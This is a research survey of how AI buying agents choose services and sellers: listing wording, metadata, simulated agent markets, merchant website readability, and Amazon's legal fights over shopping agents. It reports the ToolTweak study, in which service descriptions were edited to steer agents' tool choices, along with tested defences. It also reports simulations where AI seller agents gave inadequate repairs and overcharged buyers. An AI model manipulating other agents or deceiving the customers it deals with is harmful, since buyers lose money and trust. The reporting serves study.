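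Agents chose services described with a checkable fact, such as a weather model's resolution, about as often as those described with a superlative. Honest developers can therefore compete without boasting, but the agents did not favour them for making claims that could be verified.

The praise result seems to conflict with the *BiasBusters* finding that promotional words mattered little, but the methods differed. *BiasBusters* counted positive words in 50 existing listings, where other differences between the listings could have hidden any effect, whereas the paired test changed only the praise.

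The effect is much larger than the average gain from AI-written titles in the mock shop, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison. A shopper's agent can consider photographs, prices, reviews and familiar brands as well as wording. A service listing usually has no photographs, few reviews and little brand history, so its wording probably affects the agent's choice more.

### When praise hides a limit

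Praise sometimes led the agent to choose a service that couldn't do the job. In one task, the agent had to handle a 300 MB file and could choose between a service that accepted files up to 5 MB and one that accepted files up to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB service half the time without praise, and 80% of the time when that service's description contained all four kinds of praise.

Across the four main applications with numerical limits, praise raised nano's rate of such errors from 16% to 51%. Mini's rate rose from 0% to 21% in the two applications it attempted. Neither model chose a service that lacked the required region or language, with or without praise. The study's registered plan did not include this breakdown, and there were few numerical cases, though they covered a variety of tasks.

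Putting the limits in labelled fields helped nano choose the capable service. The next table shows how often it did so when any praise was for the other service.

| Listing format | With praise | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 49% | 84% |
| Labelled fields | 75% | 88% |

Removing the sales language from ordinary prose added 35 points, and also putting the information in labelled fields raised the gain to 38. Labelled fields mattered less when there was no sales language to distract the agent. For mini, labelled fields made no clear difference, and only removing the sales language helped.

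### What the directory can do

*Advertising to Agents* recommends that registries, the directories that list services, put capabilities and limits in fields that the registry controls, keep sales text away from agents while the agents are choosing, and randomise the order of listings. The experiments support each change, but none tested all three together, and someone would still have to check that the fields are accurate.

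Changes on the agent's side were less reliable. In an earlier exploratory test of five models, a warning that some services were commercial partners changed the choices of only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A "Sponsored" label lowered selection of the promoted service by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models.

Some directories already restrict sales language. OpenAI tells developers of ChatGPT apps to avoid "overly promotional, or comparative language" and bars descriptions that try to make the model choose one app's tools over another's. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* also advises developers to treat names and descriptions "like product copy" and test them repeatedly. This advice is compatible with the restrictions if testing makes descriptions more accurate, but developers might also use it to find wording that gets more calls without being more accurate.

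In *ToolTweak* (2025), Sneh, Yan and colleagues edited services' names and descriptions so that agents would call them more often. The edits raised the selection rate from about 20% to as much as 81%, depending on the model, without changing the services themselves.

They tested two defences. In the first, the agent's model rewrote every description in an objective style before choosing. This lowered the edited service's share from 81% to 49% with DeepSeek, but only from 74% to 63% with GPT-OSS. The rewriting didn't change the names, which may be one reason some of the advantage remained. When the edits were made with this defence in mind, the edited service's share with DeepSeek rose back to 60%.

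The other defence was to reject descriptions with suspicious perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. The edited descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average than the originals, but the two sets overlapped almost completely, so a simple cut-off would reject many honest descriptions written in ordinary language. Sneh and colleagues suggest combining perplexity with length, since the edited descriptions were much longer, but they didn't build such a filter.

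### A careless field name

A small technical decision can also lead agents to call a developer's tool less often. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tools listed under the Model Context Protocol. They changed a tool's name, description, input fields or server name and kept everything else the same.

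Input fields had the largest and most consistent effect. When two email tools differed only in the name of one field, the models chose the tool with "recipient_id" over the one with "to" in 1% to 10% of trials. They chose a tool with "receiver" in 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues think "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, which the agent doesn't have, rather than an email address. If so, avoiding that tool was a reasonable precaution, even though the field worked the same way in the experiment. Adding a description of each field removed the disadvantage.

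*BiasBusters* found that input fields mattered least, but it scrambled the fields' descriptions without renaming the fields, so both results can be right.

Position again decided many close choices. When two tools for placing orders differed only in name, all five models chose the first one 92% to 100% of the time. But when a user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool could do it, all five chose that tool even when it was listed second. As in shopping, a specific request made the agents rely less on incidental details of presentation. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, so agents that reason for longer may behave differently.

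### Who loses, and what it costs to fix

Agents are probably less likely to call a tool that works but has only a one-line description. Such listings are common. Of 169 tools named "send_email" in the data that Li and colleagues examined, 65% had only a brief description and 18% explained both the inputs and what the tool returns.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, measured how much a better description could raise a server's chance of being chosen. They collected ten groups of five real MCP servers that did equivalent jobs. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to correct errors, say when an agent should use the server, explain its inputs and outputs, and remove clutter. Across 1,000 requests, GPT-4o-mini chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time (65% to 81%, depending on the group), compared with an average of 7% for each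 of the other four.

Wang and colleagues compare the 72% with an even share of 20%, not with each server's share before the rewrite, so the gain for a particular server could be larger or smaller. Other models may also respond differently. Still, the repair required no change to the service itself. Rewriting a few paragraphs or renaming a field costs far less than rebuilding a shop's website, though renaming a field may force existing users to update their software.

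The advantage would shrink if all five developers did the same. Accurate descriptions from every developer would still help agents find the right service, but nobody would benefit if every developer simply praised their own. The experiments show that services with poor listings are chosen less often. They don't compare small providers with large ones, so they don't show whether small developers write worse listings.

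According to OpenAI's *User Interaction*, ChatGPT relies on "past usage" as well as descriptions to select which apps to surface. Usage may be a useful sign of quality, but a new service has none, and a better description may not be enough to make up for the lack.

### When the agent gets no list

Agents sometimes choose services without seeing any descriptions. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026), Ong and Vikati gave Anthropic's programming agent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as to add a feature to a software project, without naming any tools. The agent's most common response was to write the feature itself instead of using an outside product.

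When the agent did choose a product, in some categories it was almost always the same one. Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, based on the same study, shows that it chose Stripe in 64 of 70 answers about payments. It chose custom code in the other six, and never a rival payment company. Stripe may deserve its lead, and Amplifying addresses its research to tool vendors, who have an interest in the subject. But an excellent description would not have helped a rival here, because the agent had no list of products to read.

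Newer models may give less business to outside providers. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* recorded 810 choices, in which Claude Fable turned to a vendor less often than any earlier Claude model. A small service could lose work to code the agent writes itself, however good its listing is.

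## Simulated markets where agents deal with sellers' agents

In the experiments so far, sellers set out their offers in advance and the buying agent chose from what it could read. If the seller has an agent too, the two agents can exchange messages, so the buyer can ask about things that no page mentions and the seller can change the offer. Sales may then depend on how fast the seller's agent replies and how well it bargains. Researchers study this in simulated markets, where they decide what each buyer wants and control how the market works.

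### A market with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, which Microsoft Research released in October 2025, up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. The businesses sold Mexican food in one version of the market and home improvement work in the other. The researchers generated all the customers and businesses with software. One customer wanted crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

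The customer's agent first searches for businesses and gets their names and descriptions. It can then message any of them to ask about prices or parking. A business's agent replies in text or sends an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. To buy, the customer's agent sends a payment for one of the proposals.

The customer's gain from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*P* is the price paid. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. *V* is what a complete order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete order for $18 gives a gain of $40 − $18 = $22. If the customer asked for live music, a $15 order from a restaurant without it gives a loss of $15. Customer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

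The researchers compared two kinds of search. With ideal search, the agent started with the three businesses that best matched the request, and GPT-4.1 came close to the highest welfare possible. With realistic search, the agent had to write its own query and work through pages of ten results. The leading models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about amenities.

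Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Microsoft's summary of *Magentic Marketplace*, Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

### The first offer usually wins

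The researchers also recorded whether agents bought from the first, second or third business to send a proposal. The summary gives these shares:

| Customer's model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 13% | 7% |

This first-proposal bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business's place in the search results made little difference to the leading models' choices, unlike in the mock shops.

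The researchers conclude that replying first gives a business a 10 to 30 times advantage, and that speed counts for more than quality. Replying first clearly helps, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. All these rates are multiples of one in fifteen, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer 14 times and the third once. Had it made one more of those purchases from the third business instead of the first, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5.

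The test also doesn't fully support the claim about quality. The businesses in the search-position test were identical, and the researchers don't describe a different set for the proposal test. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. But an agent that pays before the second offer arrives can't know whether that one would have been better.

However, with ideal search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 did better than a random choice among fully suitable businesses would have, so they must have found lower prices. They may have compared prices by message before any formal proposals arrived. If so, agents may rush less when they already know what the alternatives cost.

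### A seller who answers in person

First-proposal bias could badly hurt sellers who answer messages in person, because they may have to finish serving a customer before replying. This is an inference, since every seller in the simulation was software.

Suppose three florists are equally good, and two have agents that reply within seconds. The third reads messages herself when she isn't serving customers, and always replies last. If the rates in the table applied, she would get none of GPT-4o's orders and 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, compared with 33% if the agents had no bias. A lower price wouldn't help her if the agent had already paid someone else. Better-structured data would help only if it let the agent buy without waiting for her reply.

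The effect could be smaller in real markets. An agent that orders flowers for a June wedding has time to collect quotes, and its owner could tell it to wait until the next day. The florist could also have software send a standard quote while she's busy. The cost of that software would resemble the gate tax on AI writing help.

Some tasks may need a phone call, which is a bigger obstacle than a slow reply. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which customers had assistants that could cancel an unwanted extra. These customers cancelled in time on 97% of rentals when they could cancel online, but on at most 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone. The simulated sellers used the phone to obstruct customers, whereas a small firm may have no other system. The 13% figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers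 measured the failure rates for some obstacles and assumed them for others.

### When the seller knows more than the buyer

When a car's warning light comes on, the mechanic can find out whether the car needs a cheap sensor or an expensive gearbox repair, but the owner can't, and may never learn whether an expensive repair was necessary. Economists call such a repair a credence good because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what is needed.

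*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets with four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1. Half of the buyers' problems are big and half are small. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer gets 10 if the repair works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Each market ran for 16 rounds, and the paper compares the results with an earlier experiment in which people played almost the same game.

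The table covers markets where buyers couldn't recognise a seller from one round to the next and the AI sellers weren't told what to aim for. In the last two columns, buyers could check which repair they had received, so sellers couldn't charge for the expensive repair and do the cheap one.

| | People, no check | AI, no check | People, with check | AI, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers per active seller | 1.54 | 3.03 | 1.63 | 3.37 |
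| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 5.19 | 2.70 |
| Big problems given the cheap repair | 73% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Cheap repairs charged as expensive | 79% | 62% | – | – |
| Buyer's profit per round | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.18 | 1.33 |
| Seller's profit per round | 2.36 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 0.69 |

In the AI markets, a single seller usually got nearly all the business in a round, while human buyers spread theirs across about two sellers. Erlei and Meub ran 16 versions, varying the rules and the instructions to the sellers. Trade was more concentrated among AI agents than among people in all 16, but prices were lower in 14. These markets would therefore seem to be working well if competition were judged by price alone.

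Lower prices did not always leave buyers better off. When buyers could check the repair, AI buyers paid about half as much as human buyers but earned 1.33 per round, compared with 2.18 for people. The AI buyers would have earned more by staying out of the market. A price of 2.70 covers only the cheap repair, and sellers provided that repair even for big problems.

Erlei and Meub found that the AI buyers chose mainly on price and gave little weight to which repair was more profitable for the seller. An honest mechanic who charged enough to do the job properly could therefore lose business to a dishonest one with a lower price. This differs from a bias towards sellers that machines can read easily, since all the sellers presented their prices in the same way, but both could drive out good businesses.

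The design may explain much of the concentration, since all four buyers ran the same model and saw the same prices. The figures also describe single rounds, so they don't show that one seller dominated from start to finish.

The sellers' instructions also had a large effect. In the market without checks, sellers told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer gave the cheap repair for just 2% of big problems. Buyers then earned 5.55 per round, but the sellers made almost no profit.

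### Does a seller with a weaker agent lose out?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over real cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller, bargaining for up to 30 rounds. To estimate the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared deals where DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides with deals where a weaker model replaced it on one side.

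| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

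A weak agent cost sellers much more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues say that sellers with weak agents earned 9.5% less on average, but this is the fall in the price they received, and their profits would have fallen further. Suppose an item lists at $100 and costs the seller $75. At the average discounts in the table, DeepSeek-R1 would sell it for about $94 and make $19, while GPT-3.5 would sell it for about $83 and make $8, or 60% less. The average payment in the study was about $1.4 million, so property dominates the table's last column, and the discounts are a better guide to ordinary goods.

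These sellers got lower prices, but each negotiation had only one buyer and one seller, so they couldn't lose customers to a rival. In a market with rivals, a seller whose agent gives in easily might win more orders. GPT-3.5 closed more deals than most models but made the lowest total profit, and it accepted prices below cost in about 6% of cases.

In a more recent experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees' agents then bargained on the office messaging system without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

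Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for research. In two of them, each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one market, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while in another, Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Items offered by Opus were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance.

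People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so a small seller may not be able to make up for a cheap agent with better instructions.

The goods and their owners were real, but the comparison between models relies on deals that nobody carried out, because everyone had Opus in the market whose deals were honoured. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic sells access to the models it compared. It's also unclear how long such gaps last, because a small firm can rent a strong model if the price is low enough. A strong agent may still give away information. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), software on the seller's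 side could estimate a shopper's maximum price from the buying agent's conversation.

### When prices and sellers respond

Simulated markets are good at showing that a behaviour exists and what causes it, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. They are much less reliable for predicting market shares. The businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* have no history or regular customers, and they can't learn from lost sales. A real business that kept losing to faster rivals might buy a faster system or close. If every business bought a faster system, speed would no longer give any of them an advantage.

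Two simulations from 2026 let the market respond, and in both, its response changed the result. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 LLM agents choose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier. But each carrier had limited capacity and raised its prices when demand exceeded it. If demand was three times capacity, for example, the carrier's price rose by 20% the next day.

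This pushed agents towards other carriers, including newcomers with no ratings. The newcomers got work, and their ratings came to reflect how reliable they were. An experiment that stopped after the first day would have suggested that newcomers had no chance of getting work.

In other markets, there may be nothing to push buyers away from the favourite. A lorry has limited space, but a software service can usually take on more customers without raising its price, and a large retailer can order more stock. The same 20 carriers also stayed in the market throughout, so the simulation doesn't show whether a new firm could survive long enough to earn its ratings.

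In the freight market, when the platform showed agents how much capacity each carrier had left, concentration fell by a third and the benefit to buyers doubled. Mixing models from different companies and shuffling the list had no clear effect.

In Huang and Xiao's car-rental market, the sellers were LLMs that could change their prices and fees. The assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when the researchers kept the sellers' terms fixed, but only $8.70 when sellers could change them. The sellers cut the fees that assistants helped customers avoid and raised the daily rate. A simulation with fixed terms would have overstated the savings by more than half.

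### Would an agent choose a human seller or an AI seller?

No published experiment seems to have had agents choose between a human seller and an AI seller with the same offer. In *Project Deal*, Claude did all the selling. In one version of *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market where LLM agents hire each other, each agent learns which model family it is trading with. This version can test for favouritism between models, but it has no human sellers.

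The closest evidence is about forecasts. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, together with the actual outcomes. One forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models then bet on which would do better next. The human and the algorithm were each the better forecaster in half the trials, so a model that always picked the better one would have bet on the algorithm half the time. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time.

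The same models rated human experts as more trustworthy when asked directly, so a model's trust ratings are a poor guide to its choices. In January 2026, the researchers repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. These were much better at choosing the more accurate forecaster, and their remaining preference for algorithms was small and of borderline statistical significance.

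In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), two of five language models gave significantly lower marks to scientific papers that disclosed that an AI agent had helped produce them. Neither study involved a purchase, but together they give little reason to expect today's agents to avoid a seller just because a person runs the business.

A human seller seems more likely to lose the sale by replying slowly than by being identified as a person. Researchers could test this by labelling the same seller as a person in some trials and as software in others, and varying the reply time independently. They could run the test in *Magentic Marketplace*, since its designers say people can take part directly.

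## Measurements of real merchants and agents in use

The simulated markets contained only invented businesses, and real ones may be easier or harder for agents to deal with. In September and October 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined the websites of several hundred real merchants. They recorded whether an agent could read each site and whether its terms were clear enough to act on, but placed no orders. Their employer, Evolutionairy AI, develops a system for checking whether agents' purchases matched their owners' instructions. It has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, so it may gain if many look unprepared.

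### Which sites turn agents away

The census of 555 home pages included two visitors that identified themselves as automated. The simple one downloaded a page's code without running it, and the other opened the page in a full browser without a screen.

| What the visitor met | Simple visitor | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| A readable page | 75.3% | 76.2% |
| A challenge, refusal or error | 15.7% | 19.5% |
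| A page with almost no text | 4.3% | 0% |
| No response | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Site rules that forbid the visit | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The share of sites that neither visitor could read was 18.9% overall, but it varied by sector. It was about 8% for hotels and for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, although the sample included only 35 travel companies. The researchers drew the sample from companies that two payment processors publicly name as clients. This favours large brands, so the retail figure probably describes well-known chains better than small shops.

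Many of these companies may never have made a decision about shopping agents. Of the 119 sites that challenged or refused at least one visitor, 91 used an anti-bot service the researchers could identify, and one service accounted for 61 of those. Twenty-five sites let the simple visitor in and refused the browser, while ten did the reverse. Twelve sites published llms.txt, a file meant to guide language models around a site, even though neither visitor could read their home page. Sites can also give automated visitors instructions in a robots.txt file. Of the 428 sites where the researchers could read this file, only 44 told any AI crawler or agent to stay out completely.

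The census doesn't show that sites refused these visitors for declaring what they were, because the researchers sent no undeclared visitor for comparison. They ran a similar test on the three large brands whose offer pages had refused both visitors. An AI assistant operating a person's ordinary browser, with the person present and approving each step, could read all three sites. But that browser also ran on the person's own device, so the declaration wasn't the only difference.

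### Readable pages without a final price

Reading the pages left either the total price or the refund terms unclear at all four of the large brands that the researchers examined in detail. An airline promised on one page that customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, but said on another that it would not refund part of the fare. A hotel showed a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the requested dates. A subscription service gave no equipment price before its order form, which its robots.txt file disallowed for automated visitors. These companies can afford to maintain their websites, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain the gaps. However, a single AI assistant judged all four cases, and it had helped write the criteria.

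The researchers then assessed 330 online shops, nearly all of them retailers, using fixed rules instead of an AI judge. The imagined buyer wanted one item delivered to a New York address within ten days, for no more than 25% above the displayed price, with the right to return it within 14 days. Software looked for these terms on each shop's home page, policy pages and one offer page.

Only 115 shops (35%) had enough readable information to get a ranked score. These shops did well on most counts, with a median score of about 90 out of 100. They did worst on the terms of sale, such as total cost, delivery and returns, where the average was just over 60.

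The software could work out the full price at only 18 of the 330 shops. At 137 the obstacle was tax, and at 41 it was shipping. At the remaining 134, it couldn't read the necessary pages or the rules couldn't reach a verdict. (These figures are for the simple visitor, but the browser also found a full price at 18.)

An agent may be able to buy safely from more than 18 of the shops. The rules treated the total as unknown whenever a page said that tax would apply but gave no rate, and a capable agent could look up the rate. For example, New York sales tax of just under 9% brings the price of an $80 item to about $87. If the buyer's limit is $100 and the agent knows that shipping costs $6, it can go ahead without an exact total. The software also never opened a shopping cart, where many shops show the remaining charges.

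The rules also missed some terms that the shops had published. A separate AI model checked 192 of the verdicts on terms of sale and agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures. The figure of 18 is best read as a count of shops that state everything before checkout, and it is probably too low.

The results were at least stable. The researchers repeated most of the checks a day later, and only 1.5% of the verdicts changed.

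### Are small shops harder to read?

The 330 shops came from three lists: 227 stores on a single hosted commerce platform, 13 merchants that work with a shopping-agent company, and 90 large North American retailers. The shopping-agent company, a commercial partner of Evolutionairy AI, supplied the first two lists. Comparing the first and third lists would have helped test whether size makes a shop easier to read, but de Valois-Franklin and colleagues report only combined results.

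The combined figures don't show whether large retailers or the other shops were more likely to have enough information for a ranking. The 115 shops that did could include all 90 large retailers and only 25 of the other 240 shops (10%), or no large retailers and 115 of the other 240 (48%).

The software found a full price before checkout at 18 shops. Even if all 18 were large retailers, they would make up only 20% of that list, and if all 18 were on the hosted platform, they would make up 8% of its stores. In both groups, then, the software found no full price before checkout for most shops. Some of those shops may still have stated one, on pages that the software couldn't read or in terms that the rules couldn't settle.

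Both large brands and small merchants use hosted platforms, so a fair test would have to record a merchant's size and its type of website separately.

The census suggests that platforms do some of the work of making shops readable to machines. The researchers looked for a UCP profile, a file that agents read to learn how to deal with a shop under the Universal Commerce Protocol. They found one at 28 of the 429 sites where they could check, and 21 of the 28 pointed to storefronts on the same hosted platform. The sample leans towards big companies, so even some well-known merchants may have got the file from their platform. The researchers didn't record whether the platform or the merchant had set it up, but they plan to do so in future.

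### How agents reach shops at the end of 2026

OpenAI first tried to let shoppers complete the whole purchase in ChatGPT. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*, Instant Checkout began in September 2025 with US sellers on Etsy, and Shopify merchants were to follow. The first sellers included many small ones, who got access because Etsy had made a deal with OpenAI.

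In March 2026, OpenAI said that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough and that it would focus on helping people find products. However, TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

OpenAI uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard it developed with the payments company Stripe, for product data. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and several other large retailers had connected to it by March, and Walmart had built its own app inside ChatGPT. Shopify told its merchants in an email that the ChatGPT channel would "launch by default" and that they could change the settings, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). The buyer pays on the merchant's own site, which opens in a browser within the app.

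The newest agents can also buy from shops that have made no arrangements with anyone. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser and fills in forms on its own computer in Meta's cloud. It asks its user before buying, then pays with a one-time card number from Link, a Stripe service. A shop may therefore need only an ordinary website that accepts cards to sell to the agent. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that an inspection of Muse's code found three checkout paths, so a browser may not be its only way to pay.

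OpenAI announced a rival, Dots, three weeks after Muse. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), each Dot also gets its own cloud computer. Both products had reached Britain by early December, as The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports.

A browser gives an agent access to far more shops than any one protocol does. But in the mock-shop tests, agents were slower and less accurate on ordinary pages than on any other route. If that is still true of Muse and Dots, shops with a direct connection will keep some advantage even when agents can visit all the others.

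Muse could help unknown sellers because, on eligible purchases, Link covers lost or damaged items and guarantees returns. A buyer has less reason to pay extra for a familiar name when someone other than the seller promises the refund. Researchers could test whether the guarantee affects which shop Muse chooses by removing it in half of the trials.

### Amazon's blocks

The largest obstacle to these agents so far comes from Amazon. In September 2026, it blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant entirely. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

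The security concern is legitimate, because an agent with access to a customer's account can do serious damage. But Amazon also has its own shopping agents, and customers who send someone else's agent don't see Amazon's recommendations or advertisements, so Amazon would have a commercial reason to impose the same block.

Amazon has had less success in court. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for the user. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which would have kept the agent off its site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction and then lifted it on 4 August.

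The decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. When the user asks its agent to find something on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith wrote for the court that the user entered Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed them.

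The court also noted that the Act is mainly a criminal law, so judges should resolve any ambiguity against liability. If Perplexity were breaking it, customers who used the agent might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with Comet.

Amazon also argued that the agent might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The court found only weak evidence that this would harm Amazon, since customers had chosen to use the agent and might not blame Amazon for the agent's mistakes.

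The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" on the evidence in this case, which now returns to the lower court, and it leaves other legal claims open. Amazon may still restrict agents through the terms its users accept. The ruling does not require Amazon to let any agent in, and Amazon blocked Muse within seven weeks. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

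Muse and Dots may not be able to rely on the same reasoning. Comet's browser runs on the customer's machine, but Muse's runs on a computer in Meta's cloud. A court could decide that the customer is still the one visiting Amazon, using Meta's computer, or that Meta is the visitor. Smith expressly left open what would happen if a company exercised more control over its agent.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a signal that would have told Amazon an agent was active and let Amazon block it. If agents that identify themselves get blocked and those that don't get through, developers have a reason not to identify their agents, and merchants can no longer tell a trusted agent from a harmful bot. Signed requests could help, because a site could verify who runs an agent before deciding whether to admit it, but they wouldn't help an agent whose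 operator the site has already decided to exclude.

### Four kinds of seller

At the end of 2026, a one-person shop on Shopify is generally more accessible to AI buying agents than Amazon is, so small sellers are not always harder for agents to read.

| Seller | Example | What a buying agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Large and open | Target or Best Buy | Product data that the retailer sends to ChatGPT |
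| Large and closed | Amazon | A block on Muse, with more planned |
| Small and hosted | A one-person shop on Shopify | Product data that the platform sends to ChatGPT by default |
| Small and independent | A shop with its own website | Whatever the site shows, if its security software admits the agent |

These labels depend on the agent. A retailer that sends its catalogue to ChatGPT might still block an unfamiliar bot, and Amazon is open to its own agents.

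The effect on small independent shops is the hardest to judge. A plain website with prices, stock and delivery charges in the text may be easier for agents to read than a chain's elaborate one. OpenAI accepts direct product feeds only from approved partners, but a merchant can also send data through other companies, including Stripe and Salesforce. But a small firm may have nobody to notice that its security software is blocking agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues did not assess independent shops as a group, so how often such blocking happens is unknown.

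Two sellers that are equally hard for agents to read can lose very different amounts of business. A shopper whose agent can't open Amazon already knows Amazon exists and can visit the site directly, but if the agent can't open a small bookbinder's website, the shopper will probably never hear of the bookbinder. Blocking agents can therefore be a reasonable strategy for Amazon, while a small shop that does the same could lose a customer it never knew about.

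Amazon's block also affects the many small businesses that sell through its marketplace. Muse cannot reach those that have no other shop, even if they want it to. Small sellers on hosted platforms do not decide whether agents can reach them.

Some small shops may benefit when large ones block AI agents. If Muse can't buy a kettle from Amazon, it may buy one from a shop that allows agents, though its user might decline the purchase and order from Amazon directly. A shop that allows agents may still not be shortlisted. Shopify speaks of "millions" of merchants in ChatGPT, and an agent's shortlist has room for very few.

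### Plumbers, salons and other businesses that answer the phone

The assessment of 330 merchants included only those with online stores, so it left out many local services, such as plumbers who take jobs by phone. These services are the most likely to depend on a person answering.

Agents may still be able to reach some of them. Meta says that Muse can send emails with its owner's approval, negotiate, and keep working after its owner closes the app. Someone with a leaking tap could ask it to email three plumbers and report back in the evening, giving each a few hours to reply. In *Magentic Marketplace*, by contrast, the customers' agents mostly accepted the first proposal that arrived. A plumber who deals with customers only by phone would need an agent that makes calls or a customer willing to call.

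WhatsApp is a less certain route. People can give Muse instructions there, but Muse may not be able to use it to message businesses.

Price is a harder problem than contact, because a plumber often can't quote for a job before seeing it. The criteria that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues used offer a partial solution. An agent with a budget doesn't need an exact total if the seller states a firm upper limit. A plumber might publish a call-out fee of £60 and promise that replacing a standard kitchen tap will cost no more than £180 in all. An agent with a limit of £200 could then book the visit without knowing the final bill. Unusual jobs would still need an inspection before the plumber could set a price.

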